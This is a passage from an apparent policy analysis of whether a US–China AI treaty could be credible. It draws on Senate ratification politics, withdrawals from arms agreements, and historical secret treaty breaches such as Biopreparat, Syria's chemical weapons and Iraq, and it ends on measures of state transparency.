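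| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president (g = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Deciding senator (g = 1) | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Hawkish expert (g = 1.44) | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.39 |

The senator wants the treaty only if the rival will comply. The president has better intelligence about that, but he wants the treaty either way because he would like to spend less on weapons. The senator therefore can't infer from his signature whether the rival will comply. If the president were as hawkish as the senator, he would sign only if he expected compliance, so the senator could treat his signature as evidence of it.

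The dovish president needs an endorsement from a legislator who knows as much as he does and has a reputation for toughness. Suppose the expert in the table belongs to the other party and gains 0.15 politically from defeating the president. If the rival is going to comply, a concession worth 0.05 is enough to win her endorsement. If the rival is going to cheat, she will want 0.23. Other senators can see the size of the concession, so her endorsement is still informative even though she received something for it.

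Kreps and colleagues call this extra cost the ratification premium and expect presidents to pay it in military spending that the treaty doesn't cover. They test this on two pairs of nuclear treaties. In 1972 Nixon's agreements with the Soviet Union passed the Senate 88–2. He promised the military new submarines and bombers, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" that anyway. Carter had a much harder time with the next agreement, SALT II. He had asked for a real increase of 3 percent in defence spending, but Senator Sam Nunn, a respected Democratic hawk, wanted 4 to 5. In December 1979 Carter announced about 4 percent. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he withdrew the treaty.

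The US Senate unanimously approved George W. Bush's 2002 arms treaty with Russia. In 2010 it voted 71–26 for Obama's New START, which limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, after he agreed to a major modernisation of the American arsenal.

Four cases can't rule out other explanations, and events in Afghanistan could have blocked SALT II's ratification under any president. But the account of Nunn's bargaining is persuasive, because Carter later confirmed that the senator had used the treaty to get more defence spending.

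Concessions made to win senators' votes might defeat the purpose of an AI treaty. Money for submarines doesn't undo a limit on missiles, but a senator might ask for a larger military AI programme or an exemption for classified training runs, and either could bring back the capability that the treaty was supposed to restrain. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered, but Beijing would have better reason to object to concessions like these. American negotiators should settle in advance which concessions they could make to senators without undermining the agreement.

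The model also implies that growing hostility between the parties raises the premium, especially for Democrats. Kreps and colleagues expect presidents who face a high premium to look for legal forms that avoid the Senate, as Obama did with Iran.

### The Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran accepted intrusive inspections and limits on uranium enrichment for ten years or more, and in return the others lifted sanctions. The State Department later told Congress that the plan rested on political commitments, that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it.

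Obama chose this form because he didn't have the votes for a treaty. Republicans held 54 Senate seats, and when a congressman asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the deal wasn't a treaty, he answered, "you can't pass a treaty anymore". A political commitment also made it easier to adjust the terms and to restore sanctions quickly if Iran cheated, but Obama seems unlikely to have chosen it for those reasons if 67 senators had supported a treaty.

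Iran's leaders knew about the weakness. In March 2015, during the talks, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republicans told them in an open letter that Congress had to approve a binding treaty, and that the next president could revoke anything less "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister replied that a revocation would violate international law. Many Democrats accused the senators of sabotaging the negotiations, which may have been the intention, but the next president did withdraw from the deal, as the letter had warned.

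A law passed that spring gave Congress 60 days to disapprove the deal. In September, 58 senators voted to move to a final vote on disapproval and 42 voted against. The motion needed 60 votes, so the deal survived with the support of 42 senators, 25 fewer than a treaty would have needed.

Donald Trump campaigned against the Iran nuclear deal and withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. The European parties stayed in, but their companies pulled out of Iran rather than risk American penalties. Iran continued to comply for about a year and then began to exceed the limits in steps. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade and far above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent.

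Joe Biden tried to revive the agreement. Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that a later president wouldn't leave again, and the Americans answered that no president could give one. The talks failed. American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and in 2026 the two countries went to war. Nobody can say whether the deal would have prevented that, and some of its limits would have expired by then.

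The drafters put enormous effort into detecting Iranian cheating on the nuclear deal, but the United States, a democracy, was the party that withdrew. A change of president was enough to cause the withdrawal, and because it was done openly, an inspection system would have made no difference. A Chinese official considering an AI pledge from Washington will know this history and will probably worry less about secret American data centres than about the 2028 election.

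### Would ratification have saved it?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 suggests that it might have delayed the end. The treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles, and the Senate approved it 88–2. Either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. In December 2001 George W. Bush, who wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited, gave notice. He didn't ask Congress. Thirty-two members of the House sued, a court dismissed the case, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Russia abandoned START II, another ratified arms treaty, the next day. (Trump ended the INF Treaty of 1987, which had passed 93–5, in the same way in 2019.)

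Ratification gave the Russians six months' warning but no veto. The warning was valuable because missile defences take years to build. It would be much less useful for AI, because a laboratory that already had the chips could complete a large training run in six months. An AI treaty would need a longer notice period or a rule that keeps the limits on training in force until the notice period ends.

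But the United States stayed in the missile defence treaty for thirty years and in the Iran deal for less than three. Part of the reason is that a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so only agreements with broad support become treaties. Nearly all senators of both parties had supported the missile defence treaty, and the five presidents between Nixon and George W. Bush kept it. The Iran deal as written could not have won the 67 votes needed for a treaty in 2015. A version that could would probably have had harsher terms, which Iran might have refused.

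New START had a different weakness, its expiry date. It took effect in 2011 for ten years. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the treaty allowed one five-year extension, which Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed on in 2021. In 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, and the Russian parliament unanimously approved the suspension the next day. Russian law had given parliament a role in ratifying the treaty, but under a personalist ruler that role was not a constraint.

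Russia's behaviour changed less than its legal position. Inspections and data exchanges stopped, but Moscow said it would respect the treaty's numerical limits. According to Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the State Department concluded in January 2025 that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024 but had not exceeded it by a large amount. Self-interest was apparently enough to keep Russia near the limits for a while. But Washington lost the ability to check, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, warns that without such information each side will plan for the worst.

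In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called it a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. American officials want a new treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and deals with China's growing arsenal. RFE/RL quotes Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno calling a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate".

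By October the United States and Russia had neither a treaty nor a tacit understanding limiting their arsenals, and they were not discussing a new treaty, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports no concrete agreement on arms control. China still insists that the other two cut first. It has somewhat more than 600 warheads and they have more than 5,000 each, so Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) is right that China has less reason to accept limits.

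### Do democracies keep their agreements better?

The statistical evidence favours democracies in some areas, though less clearly than one might expect. In 2000 Beth Simmons published a study of an International Monetary Fund rule that forbids governments to restrict payments for ordinary trade. She found that countries with a strong rule of law complied with it more reliably, but that democracy didn't help once she accounted for the rule of law. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that the countries that signed were the ones ready to comply, so much of the apparent effect of signing came from who chose to sign. The same doubt applies to any comparison of ratified and unratified AI pledges.

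Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009) examined whether states were more likely to violate military alliances between 1919 and 1989 when a new leader relied on different social groups for support than the previous one had. Such a change made violations more likely in autocracies but made no clear difference in democracies. The researchers explain this by arguing that democratic institutions restrain new leaders from changing foreign policy abruptly.

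The Iran deal doesn't refute the finding that democracies are reliable allies, though it is an obvious counterexample. Alliances usually have support across parties and often go through a legislature, whereas the deal had the support of one American party and never had majority approval in Congress. The finding may therefore apply to an AI treaty with bipartisan support but not to a pledge that one president made alone. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch, however, argued in 2004 that democracies can be less reliable allies, because majorities shift and new governments bring new preferences.

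Democracies also change leaders more often, which gives a long agreement more chances to fail. Suppose each new American president has a 10 percent chance of abandoning an AI treaty and each new Chinese leader has a 25 percent chance. Over twelve years, the United States might have three new presidents and China one new leader. The treaty would then have a 73 percent chance of surviving the American changes and a 75 percent chance of surviving the Chinese one. The numbers are invented, but they show that a country can be more reliable at each change of leader without being more reliable over the life of an agreement.

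Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez (2014) compared autocracies with one another, using a large dataset of events reported in the news. Party-states cooperated more with other countries than personalist regimes did. Mattes and Rodríguez argue that this is because party-state leaders must answer to colleagues, have less freedom to change policy and run somewhat more transparent governments. Their data count cooperative acts rather than promises kept, so they are only indirect evidence about reliability. If China has become more personalist under Xi, its advantage over personalist regimes may be shrinking. Xi has also named no successor, so foreigners can't tell which groups the next leader will depend on, the factor that mattered in the alliance study.

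### Counting the votes for an AI treaty

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. They will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026); the Democratic figure includes two independents who sit with the party. In the House they led 254 to 168 in mid-November with 13 races undecided, as Arab News' *Democrat Colom wins Mississippi Senate seat* reported. If every member votes and every Democrat is in favour, an AI agreement needs the following support:

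| Route | Senate votes needed | Republican senators needed | House votes needed | Republican House members needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 | 11 | None | None |
| Statute the president signs | 60 to end debate | 4 | 218 | None |
| Statute over a veto | 67 | 11 | 290 | 23 to 36 |
| Executive agreement or political commitment | None | None | None | None |

A two-thirds vote would need eleven Republicans, a quarter of the party's senators. In the votes that Kreps and colleagues collected, 32 percent of Republicans supported New START. The same share of Republicans in the new Senate would produce 14 votes, for a total of 70. Only 7 percent supported the test ban treaty, which would mean 3 votes and a total of 59, one short of the 60 needed to end debate even on a statute. Whether a treaty could reach two-thirds therefore depends on whether Republicans see AI restraint as more like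 New START or the test ban.

Some Republicans might be willing. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, names Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among the Republican senators who have pushed for action on AI. Its post-election podcast describes 60 votes for an AI bill as achievable, but 67 and 290 as unlikely at the current level of concern. The group wants regulation and slower AI development, so it has no obvious reason to understate the chances.

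The count leaves out the president, who matters most because the Senate can consider a treaty only if he submits it. Trump opposes binding rules for AI. Congress could override his veto of a domestic law, but it can't negotiate with China. If he changed his mind, he would have the advantage Nixon had in approaching China, since few people would suspect him of restraining American AI out of softness. Eleven Republican votes would then be fairly easy to find, and he might have more trouble with Democrats who thought his treaty too weak or didn't want to give him a victory.

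Congress could do more about withdrawal from an agreement than about entry into one. It could write the promised limits into a statute, which would remain law even if a later president left the agreement, though that president might enforce it half-heartedly. It could also forbid withdrawal without its consent, as it did for NATO in the annual defence bill, which presidents find hard to veto. The courts might not uphold such a restriction, but a president who ignored it would at least have to fight Congress over it in public.

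Without a treaty or a statute, Trump could still make a political commitment to Xi on his own. If he made one early in 2027, his successor would be free to drop it in January 2029, about two years later.

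## How long a secret breach could last

A president who drops an agreement openly at least lets the other parties know to stop relying on it, but when a government cheats in secret, they keep observing limits that it has already abandoned. In the inequality, p is the chance that they discover the breach in time to respond, so it depends on how long a government can keep the breach secret. No international cap on AI training exists, so the evidence has to come from weapons treaties.

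In most known cases, foreign governments had a clue years before anyone could prove a breach, and the accused government spent those years offering innocent explanations. The first clue and the proof therefore need separate dates.

### Biopreparat and a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. The convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

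The Soviet leadership enlarged its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines and did enough of that work to make the cover believable. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* reports that Biopreparat had 50,000 employees at 52 facilities. Other estimates put the whole Soviet programme, including the military laboratories, at up to 65,000 people.

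The first clue came from an accident in April 1979, when a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city closed to foreigners, released anthrax into the air, killing at least 64 people. The authorities blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB took away hospital records. That autumn a Russian émigré magazine in West Germany printed rumours of the outbreak. In March 1980, during the convention's first review conference in Geneva, the US government asked the Soviet government what had happened and was also told that infected meat was the cause.

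Some Western experts believed this story, although the Guardian (2001), in an obituary of one of the programme's scientists, claims that they never accepted it. People do catch anthrax from infected meat, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA consulted in 1980, came to think the explanation plausible. Soviet doctors presented it to American scientists in 1988 and persuaded many of them. The Reagan administration's weak "Yellow Rain" accusations had probably made those scientists more sceptical of US claims about Soviet weapons.

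Meselson eventually helped disprove the story himself. He led a team to the city in 1992, and in 1994 he and his colleagues reported that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory on 2 April 1979. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The evidence had been in Sverdlovsk for thirteen years, but no outsider could go there to collect it.

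By then Western governments had a better source in Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes and defected to Britain in October 1989 (CISSM, 2013). He revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Pasechnik said he had long been unaware that his own work violated the treaty. If an institute director could be unaware of this, thousands of more junior employees probably had no idea they had anything to report.

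The Soviet case also tests whether party insiders punish a secret breach. Some Politburo members knew about the programme, and there is no sign that any of them tried to remove a colleague for breaking the convention. The audience that Weeks describes knew about the breach but cared little about the treaty.

The foreign response was also weak at first. George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher raised Pasechnik's evidence with Mikhail Gorbachev privately because they didn't want to weaken him or endanger other arms agreements. Soviet officials denied everything but agreed to let a British-American team visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Staff had removed equipment and rehearsed their answers. At one institute, a laboratory worker mentioned research on a virus that the institute wasn't supposed to have, and his superiors promptly contradicted him. The hosts admitted nothing, but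 the visitors left convinced that Pasechnik was right.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, had helped to organise the deception. In December 1991 he joined a return visit to American sites. He wrote in his memoirs that until then he had believed the United States was running a secret programme, although Richard Nixon had publicly ended the American programme in 1969. American openness had not convinced even a well-informed Soviet official until he could walk through the buildings. Alibek defected in the autumn of 1992.

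Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, settled the main question in early 1992 when he told Bush that the American allegations were true. The admission did him little harm, since he could blame a regime he had helped to end. In April he banned offensive research by decree, but Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas conclude in their 2012 history of the programme that officials did not obey it.

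In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to visit one another's facilities. Western teams visited several civilian institutes over the next two years. In return, Russia demanded access to British and American pharmaceutical companies and used its visits there to make its own accusations. The arrangement collapsed in the mid-1990s before any foreigner had entered the main Russian military laboratories. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* records that Russia has since gone back to claiming that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme.

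### Syria and an incomplete declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Each member must declare its weapons and production sites, and the inspectors verify that it destroys them.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the autumn of 2013, a few weeks after a nerve agent attack killed more than 1,100 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility but agreed to give up its chemical weapons because it was under American and Russian pressure and wanted to avoid air strikes (The Times of Israel, *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says*). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW and the United Nations organised the removal together, and more than thirty countries and the European Union helped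 fund it, according to Uzumcu (2024), who was the OPCW's director-general during the removal. The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014.

This was a real achievement during a civil war. The OPCW verified that other countries destroyed all the declared weapons removed from Syria, and it later verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. In July 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry said the deal had removed "100 percent" of the chemical weapons, but he could only have known that about the ones Syria had declared.

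Inspectors had begun to doubt the declaration that spring. They compared it with documents, interviews and samples, and found traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had reported no such work. The government responded with amendments and new explanations, which often raised further questions. By November 2020 the OPCW had issued 86 monthly reports on Syria's progress and held more than 20 meetings with its officials but had not resolved the main discrepancies, according to al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020).

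So the inspectors could show that the declaration was false but could not say where the missing weapons were. The convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any place in another member's territory, but none demanded one in Syria. A visit that found nothing would have helped Assad, and inspectors would have needed his army's protection to get there.

The attacks were harder to hide than the stockpile. From April 2014, doctors and aid groups reported that helicopters were dropping chlorine. States need not declare chlorine because it has so many industrial uses, but using it as a weapon is forbidden. In 2016 a joint UN and OPCW team blamed the government for chlorine attacks, and in October 2017 it blamed the government for a sarin attack on Khan Sheikhoun six months earlier. Russia then used its veto to end the team's mandate.

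Assad faced modest consequences. Russia and China had already vetoed UN sanctions in February 2017. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base that April and struck again with Britain and France a year later. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. None of this threatened his hold on power, and nobody inside the regime could punish him. The failure in this case was more in F and D than in detection.

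Inspectors found the hidden stockpile only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let them go almost anywhere. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved. By May 2026, inspectors had visited over 20 of the suspected locations and resolved only 7 of the 26 outstanding issues with Syria's declaration. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. UN News' *Syria* reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, and quotes a French diplomat's warning that the finds were "only just beginning" to show how much Assad had concealed.

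Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* reports that Syria amended its declaration in June and that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first such verification in the country since 2014. An American diplomat quoted in Anews' *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (2026) described at least some of the munitions as empty. This is a reason to doubt that there was a large arsenal ready for use, but it is little guide to what the remaining sites hold. In early November inspectors identified equipment that had probably served to produce or use chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA. On 23 November a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, as Shatta (2026) reports in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*.

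Even with a cooperative host, the work is slow. Inspectors took samples from buried barrels in August 2025 but could not share the results, which showed a chemical warfare agent, until January 2026. In Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Regional fighting forced the inspectors out of the country in March. The OPCW now lacks a quarter of its annual budget, mostly because of missing American payments, so the inspectors plan to pause deployments in December (The Times of Israel, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). By October, the United States had paid a fifth of its contribution for the year. An AI inspectorate that depended on one large contributor would have the same weakness, and the contributor might be a country it was supposed to inspect.

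Proof has not persuaded everyone either. In September, after the bombs had been destroyed, Russia's UN ambassador said he had "reasonable doubts" about the findings against Assad's government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

The OPCW did well at confirming that declared items were what Syria claimed, but badly at confirming that there were no undeclared ones, a distinction that Baker and colleagues make for computing. Inspectors with patience and money can count and destroy what a government hands over, but to find what it has kept back they need access to places it would rather not show. Assad controlled that access for eleven years.

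### Iraq disarmed and was not believed

A closed state can also fail to convince anyone that it has stopped cheating. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and give them up under international supervision. Saddam Hussein's government declared part of what it had. That summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest with no inspectors present, and it kept few records.

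Iraq kept its biological weapons programme hidden for longer. Inspectors suspected it from 1991, and in 1995 they confronted Iraq with import records for laboratory supplies that no Iraqi hospital could have needed. In July Iraq admitted to an offensive programme but denied having filled any weapons. In August Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted much more and handed over a huge archive, which it said Kamel had hidden on his farm.

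After this, Iraq had little left to disclose. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, ended its nuclear programme the same year and given up its biological weapons by 1996. Although Saddam probably hoped to restart some of this work once sanctions ended, he had largely disarmed, and for years hardly any foreign government believed it.

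Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. They made more than 700 visits in under four months and found no weapons stockpiles. They did find some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began destroying the missiles. The US government treated the failure to find stockpiles as evidence that Iraq was hiding them well.

That reading was wrong but not absurd. To use invented numbers, suppose a government is 90 percent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons and thinks inspectors would find them 60 percent of the time if they existed. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should still be 78 percent sure. If it thinks they would succeed only 20 percent of the time, it should still be 88 percent sure. A clean inspection report can reassure a suspicious rival only if that rival already believes the inspectors are good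 at finding weapons, and Saddam had shown in the early 1990s that he could deceive them.

After his capture, Saddam Hussein told his American interrogators that he hadn't shown the world the weapons were gone because he feared looking weak to Iran. Missing records also kept inspectors from verifying how much Iraq had destroyed in 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer adds an explanation that depends on the regime. She argued in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that Saddam had trouble getting his own officials to cooperate with inspectors, because they had received contradictory orders before and were afraid of what would happen to them if they revealed too much. Their evasiveness looked to outsiders like a policy of concealment.

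A personalist ruler may therefore be hard to believe even when he is honest, partly because his subordinates don't believe him either. Disbelieving an honest ruler led to a war, and it is the opposite of the error in the Soviet case.

An AI agreement could easily run into the same problem of missing records. A government might secretly train a model above the agreed limit, then change its mind and delete it, but it could never prove that no copy survived. A treaty could require parties to delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and hand over the training records. Inspectors still couldn't rule out a copy, but they could compare the records with the known use of chips. Governments would also know in advance that others would hold the destruction of records against them.

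### What democracies have hidden

South Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. Like all but five of the treaty's members, it agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to report its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In August 2004 South Korea told the agency that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000 without reporting either. The amounts were far too small for a weapon. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

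The plutonium experiment took place under a military-backed dictatorship, but the uranium experiment took place under an elected president, in a country with a free press and a strong opposition. South Korea would do well on any index of political openness, yet no journalist, legislator or whistleblower exposed the experiments. Only a small group knew about them, and the subject was too obscure for anyone else to investigate.

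IAEA inspectors came closer to discovering the secret experiments. Samples they took in 1997 contained unexplained traces of plutonium. They later asked to visit the laser laboratory where the uranium work had taken place, but South Korea refused at first. In February 2004 a new agreement took effect that required it to declare more of its research and gave inspectors wider access, and South Korea confessed six months later.

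A government that knows stricter inspections are coming has a reason to admit old breaches before inspectors find them. Drafters of an AI agreement could therefore include a period before inspections begin in which parties can correct their declarations without penalty. A government might still confess to something minor to look candid about the rest, as Iraq did in 1991.

The IAEA's board expressed "serious concern" but did not refer South Korea to the Security Council, whereas it did refer Iran in 2006. Iran had concealed far more for much longer, so the two cases deserved different treatment. Still, Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's inspections at the time, later criticised the board for not formally finding South Korea in breach. The foreign response F is probably smaller when the violator is an ally of powerful states.

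The United States has had a smaller case. Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and toxins (poisons made by living things) in February 1970, but the CIA kept a small supply of shellfish toxin. Its director, William Colby, disclosed this in 1975 to a Senate committee investigating the intelligence services. A democratic institution uncovered the breach, but five years late. Nixon seems to have meant his promise, and somebody far below him disobeyed. A foreign government assessing an American AI pledge therefore has to consider agencies and companies as well as the president.

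### Years hidden

Times in the table run from the date the promise took effect or, for South Korea, from the experiment. "Proof" means evidence that the main governments that suspected a breach, or the responsible inspectors, accepted as conclusive.

| Breach | Regime | Time to first clue | Time to proof | Source of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1975 | Party-state | 4½ years | 14½ years | A defector |
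| Iraqi biological weapons, from 1991 | Personalist | Under a year | 4 years | Inspectors' import records, then a defector |
| Syrian chemical munitions, from 2013 | Personalist, with a ruling party | Half a year | 12½ years | Inspectors, after the regime fell |
| South Korean plutonium, 1982 | Dictatorship, then democracy | 15 years | 22 years | The government's own declaration |
| South Korean uranium, 2000 | Democracy | 2 to 3 years | 4 years | The government's own declaration |
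| CIA toxin, from 1970 | Democracy | None known | 5 years | The CIA's director, to the Senate |

Inspections seem to produce the first clue of a breach sooner, but they did much less to speed up proof. Inspectors had doubts about Iraq and Syria within months. The Soviet Union had no inspectors, and the first clue came from an accident more than four years later. Proof took almost as long in Syria as in the Soviet case, because the inspectors had to wait for a new government.

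The democratic breaches look shorter if one leaves out the plutonium experiment, but they were also tiny. No democracy in the table hid anything like Biopreparat. That may be because democracies can't hide such a programme, seldom want one, or have hidden one that nobody has found.

The last possibility is the table's main weakness. The table contains only discovered breaches, and the ones that lasted longest are the most likely to be missing. Suppose twenty governments begin to cheat on the same day, and each hidden breach has a 5 percent chance of exposure every year. The average breach would last twenty years. But a historian looking back after twenty years would know of only about 13 of the 20 breaches, and those would have lasted about nine years on average. Judging from those cases, she would think that breaches are exposed about twice as fast as they are.

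Undiscovered breaches can also distort the comparison between regimes. If democracies and party-states each committed ten breaches, and outsiders discovered eight of the democratic ones and three of the others, democracies would appear to cheat more. But there is also an opposite bias, because intelligence services spy harder on enemies than on allies, and most democracies with advanced technology are allied with the United States.

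The record of secret breaches is also biased toward regimes that have fallen, because investigators can search their archives. Investigators learned most about Iraq and Syria after those regimes fell, and Yeltsin's admission followed the Soviet collapse. The Chinese Communist Party still governs, so nobody has searched its files. The lack of a proven Chinese breach on the scale of Biopreparat is therefore weak evidence of compliance, but the closed files don't justify assuming that such a breach exists.

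### Which regimes seek forbidden weapons

Statistical studies avoid the problem of picking dramatic cases, but not the problem of missing cases. In *Making It Personal* (2014), Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks found that personalist dictatorships were substantially more likely than other regimes to pursue nuclear weapons. Earlier studies had mostly compared democracies with all autocracies as one group and found no consistent difference. Way and Weeks argue that personalist rulers are especially attracted to nuclear weapons as protection for their own rule, and that few people around them can object.

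Personalist regimes also stood apart in Weeks's earlier work on military threats. The nuclear finding concerns the gain G and the domestic penalty D in the inequality, but it doesn't show how well any regime keeps a secret. Personalist rulers may be quite bad at carrying out what they attempt. Braut-Hegghammer's research on Iraq and Libya describes nuclear programmes that suffered badly because the leaders mismanaged their own states.

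But a state can pursue a weapon without breaking a promise. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they didn't violate it. Iraq and Libya joined and then cheated. In *Disaggregating Noncompliance* (2012), Matthew Fuhrmann and Jeffrey Berejikian call staying out "abstention" and cheating from inside "predation". They argue that states choose between the two for different reasons, so a study that lumps them together can mislead.

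The relevant risk in judging an AI pledge is predation, where a government signs and then cheats, going ahead while its rivals hold back. A government that refuses to sign at least warns the others that it may go ahead. A regime type could be strongly associated with wanting a weapon but only weakly with cheating on a treaty, if most governments of that type that wanted the weapon never joined the treaty.

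These studies also rest on few cases. Only about twenty countries have seriously tried to get nuclear weapons, and some of them did so before the treaty existed. A handful of undiscovered programmes, or a different judgement about when a programme began, could change the estimates noticeably. Nuclear programmes are probably less likely to go undiscovered than AI programmes would be, since they need large special-purpose plants that intelligence services have spent decades learning to recognise.

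These statistics are best used as a starting point. If China has moved towards personalist rule, as its recent politics suggest, an assessor should expect it to be somewhat more tempted to cheat than the average party-state. The Soviet Union was an ordinary party-state in 1975, with a collective leadership that had removed Khrushchev a decade earlier, yet it committed the largest known breach of any arms control treaty.

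### Six months instead of fourteen years

The weapons cases unfolded over years, but an AI breach could achieve its purpose in the time it takes to train one model and start using it. Suppose that takes six months. In the invented example, deterring a leader who faces a serious domestic penalty requires a probability of discovery, p, above 0.50 over that period, while deterring a leader who faces none requires p above 0.83. If the chance of discovery is the same each month, inspectors would need about an 11 percent chance per month of discovering the breach to deter the first leader and about 26 percent to deter the second.

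Defectors are unlikely to expose a secret breach within months. FAS estimates that Biopreparat employed between 1,000 and 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens. Suppose only 1,000 people knew enough to expose the programme, and one of them, Pasechnik, did so in the 175 months between March 1975 and October 1989. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 informed insiders would face a discovery chance of about 0.6 percent a month, or a little over 3 percent in six months. A single defection is a poor basis for an estimate, and AI researchers have more contact with foreigners than Soviet weapons scientists had. But even at ten times that rate, the chance of discovery within six months would be only about 30 percent.

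An AI project could also need fewer people who know about the breach. Many engineers could work on part of a training run without knowing that its total size exceeded the limit, much as Pasechnik worked for years without understanding that he was violating a treaty.

Two features of a pledge would help shorten a secret breach. The first is a right to inspect undeclared sites within days, on suspicion alone, since waiting for proof gave Assad more than a decade. Technical checks might find hidden computing sooner, but inspectors would still need access to the site. The second is a response that begins before anyone has proof. If a party refuses an inspection, the others could suspend some of their own limits until it agrees. That threat would put pressure on a government that is stalling, while an honest government could end the suspension by letting inspectors in.

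## How open each state is, and how to measure it

Inspectors have less to uncover in a state that already publishes a great deal about itself. Opacity is the degree to which outsiders cannot observe a state's decisions, capabilities and conduct. A government can publish excellent trade figures and nothing about its military laboratories, although people often treat opacity as a single trait that autocracies have and democracies lack. An assessor therefore needs to know what each measure of openness counts.

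### Counting the blanks

The World Bank collects figures on every country's economy and society, mostly from other international organisations, which get them from national statistical offices. Many entries are blank. *Measuring Transparency* (Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, 2014) treated the blanks as evidence of how willing a government is to disclose data. Its index, known as HRV, covered 125 countries from 1980 to 2010. *Measuring Transparency, Again* (Hollyer, Ge and colleagues, 2024) extended the index to 2015 and added 24 countries from 1993, using 228 variables.

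A simple count of blanks would treat all variables alike, although some are harder to collect or more embarrassing to publish. The index instead assumes that

**probability of reporting an item = 1 / (1 + e^−(δ + β × T))**

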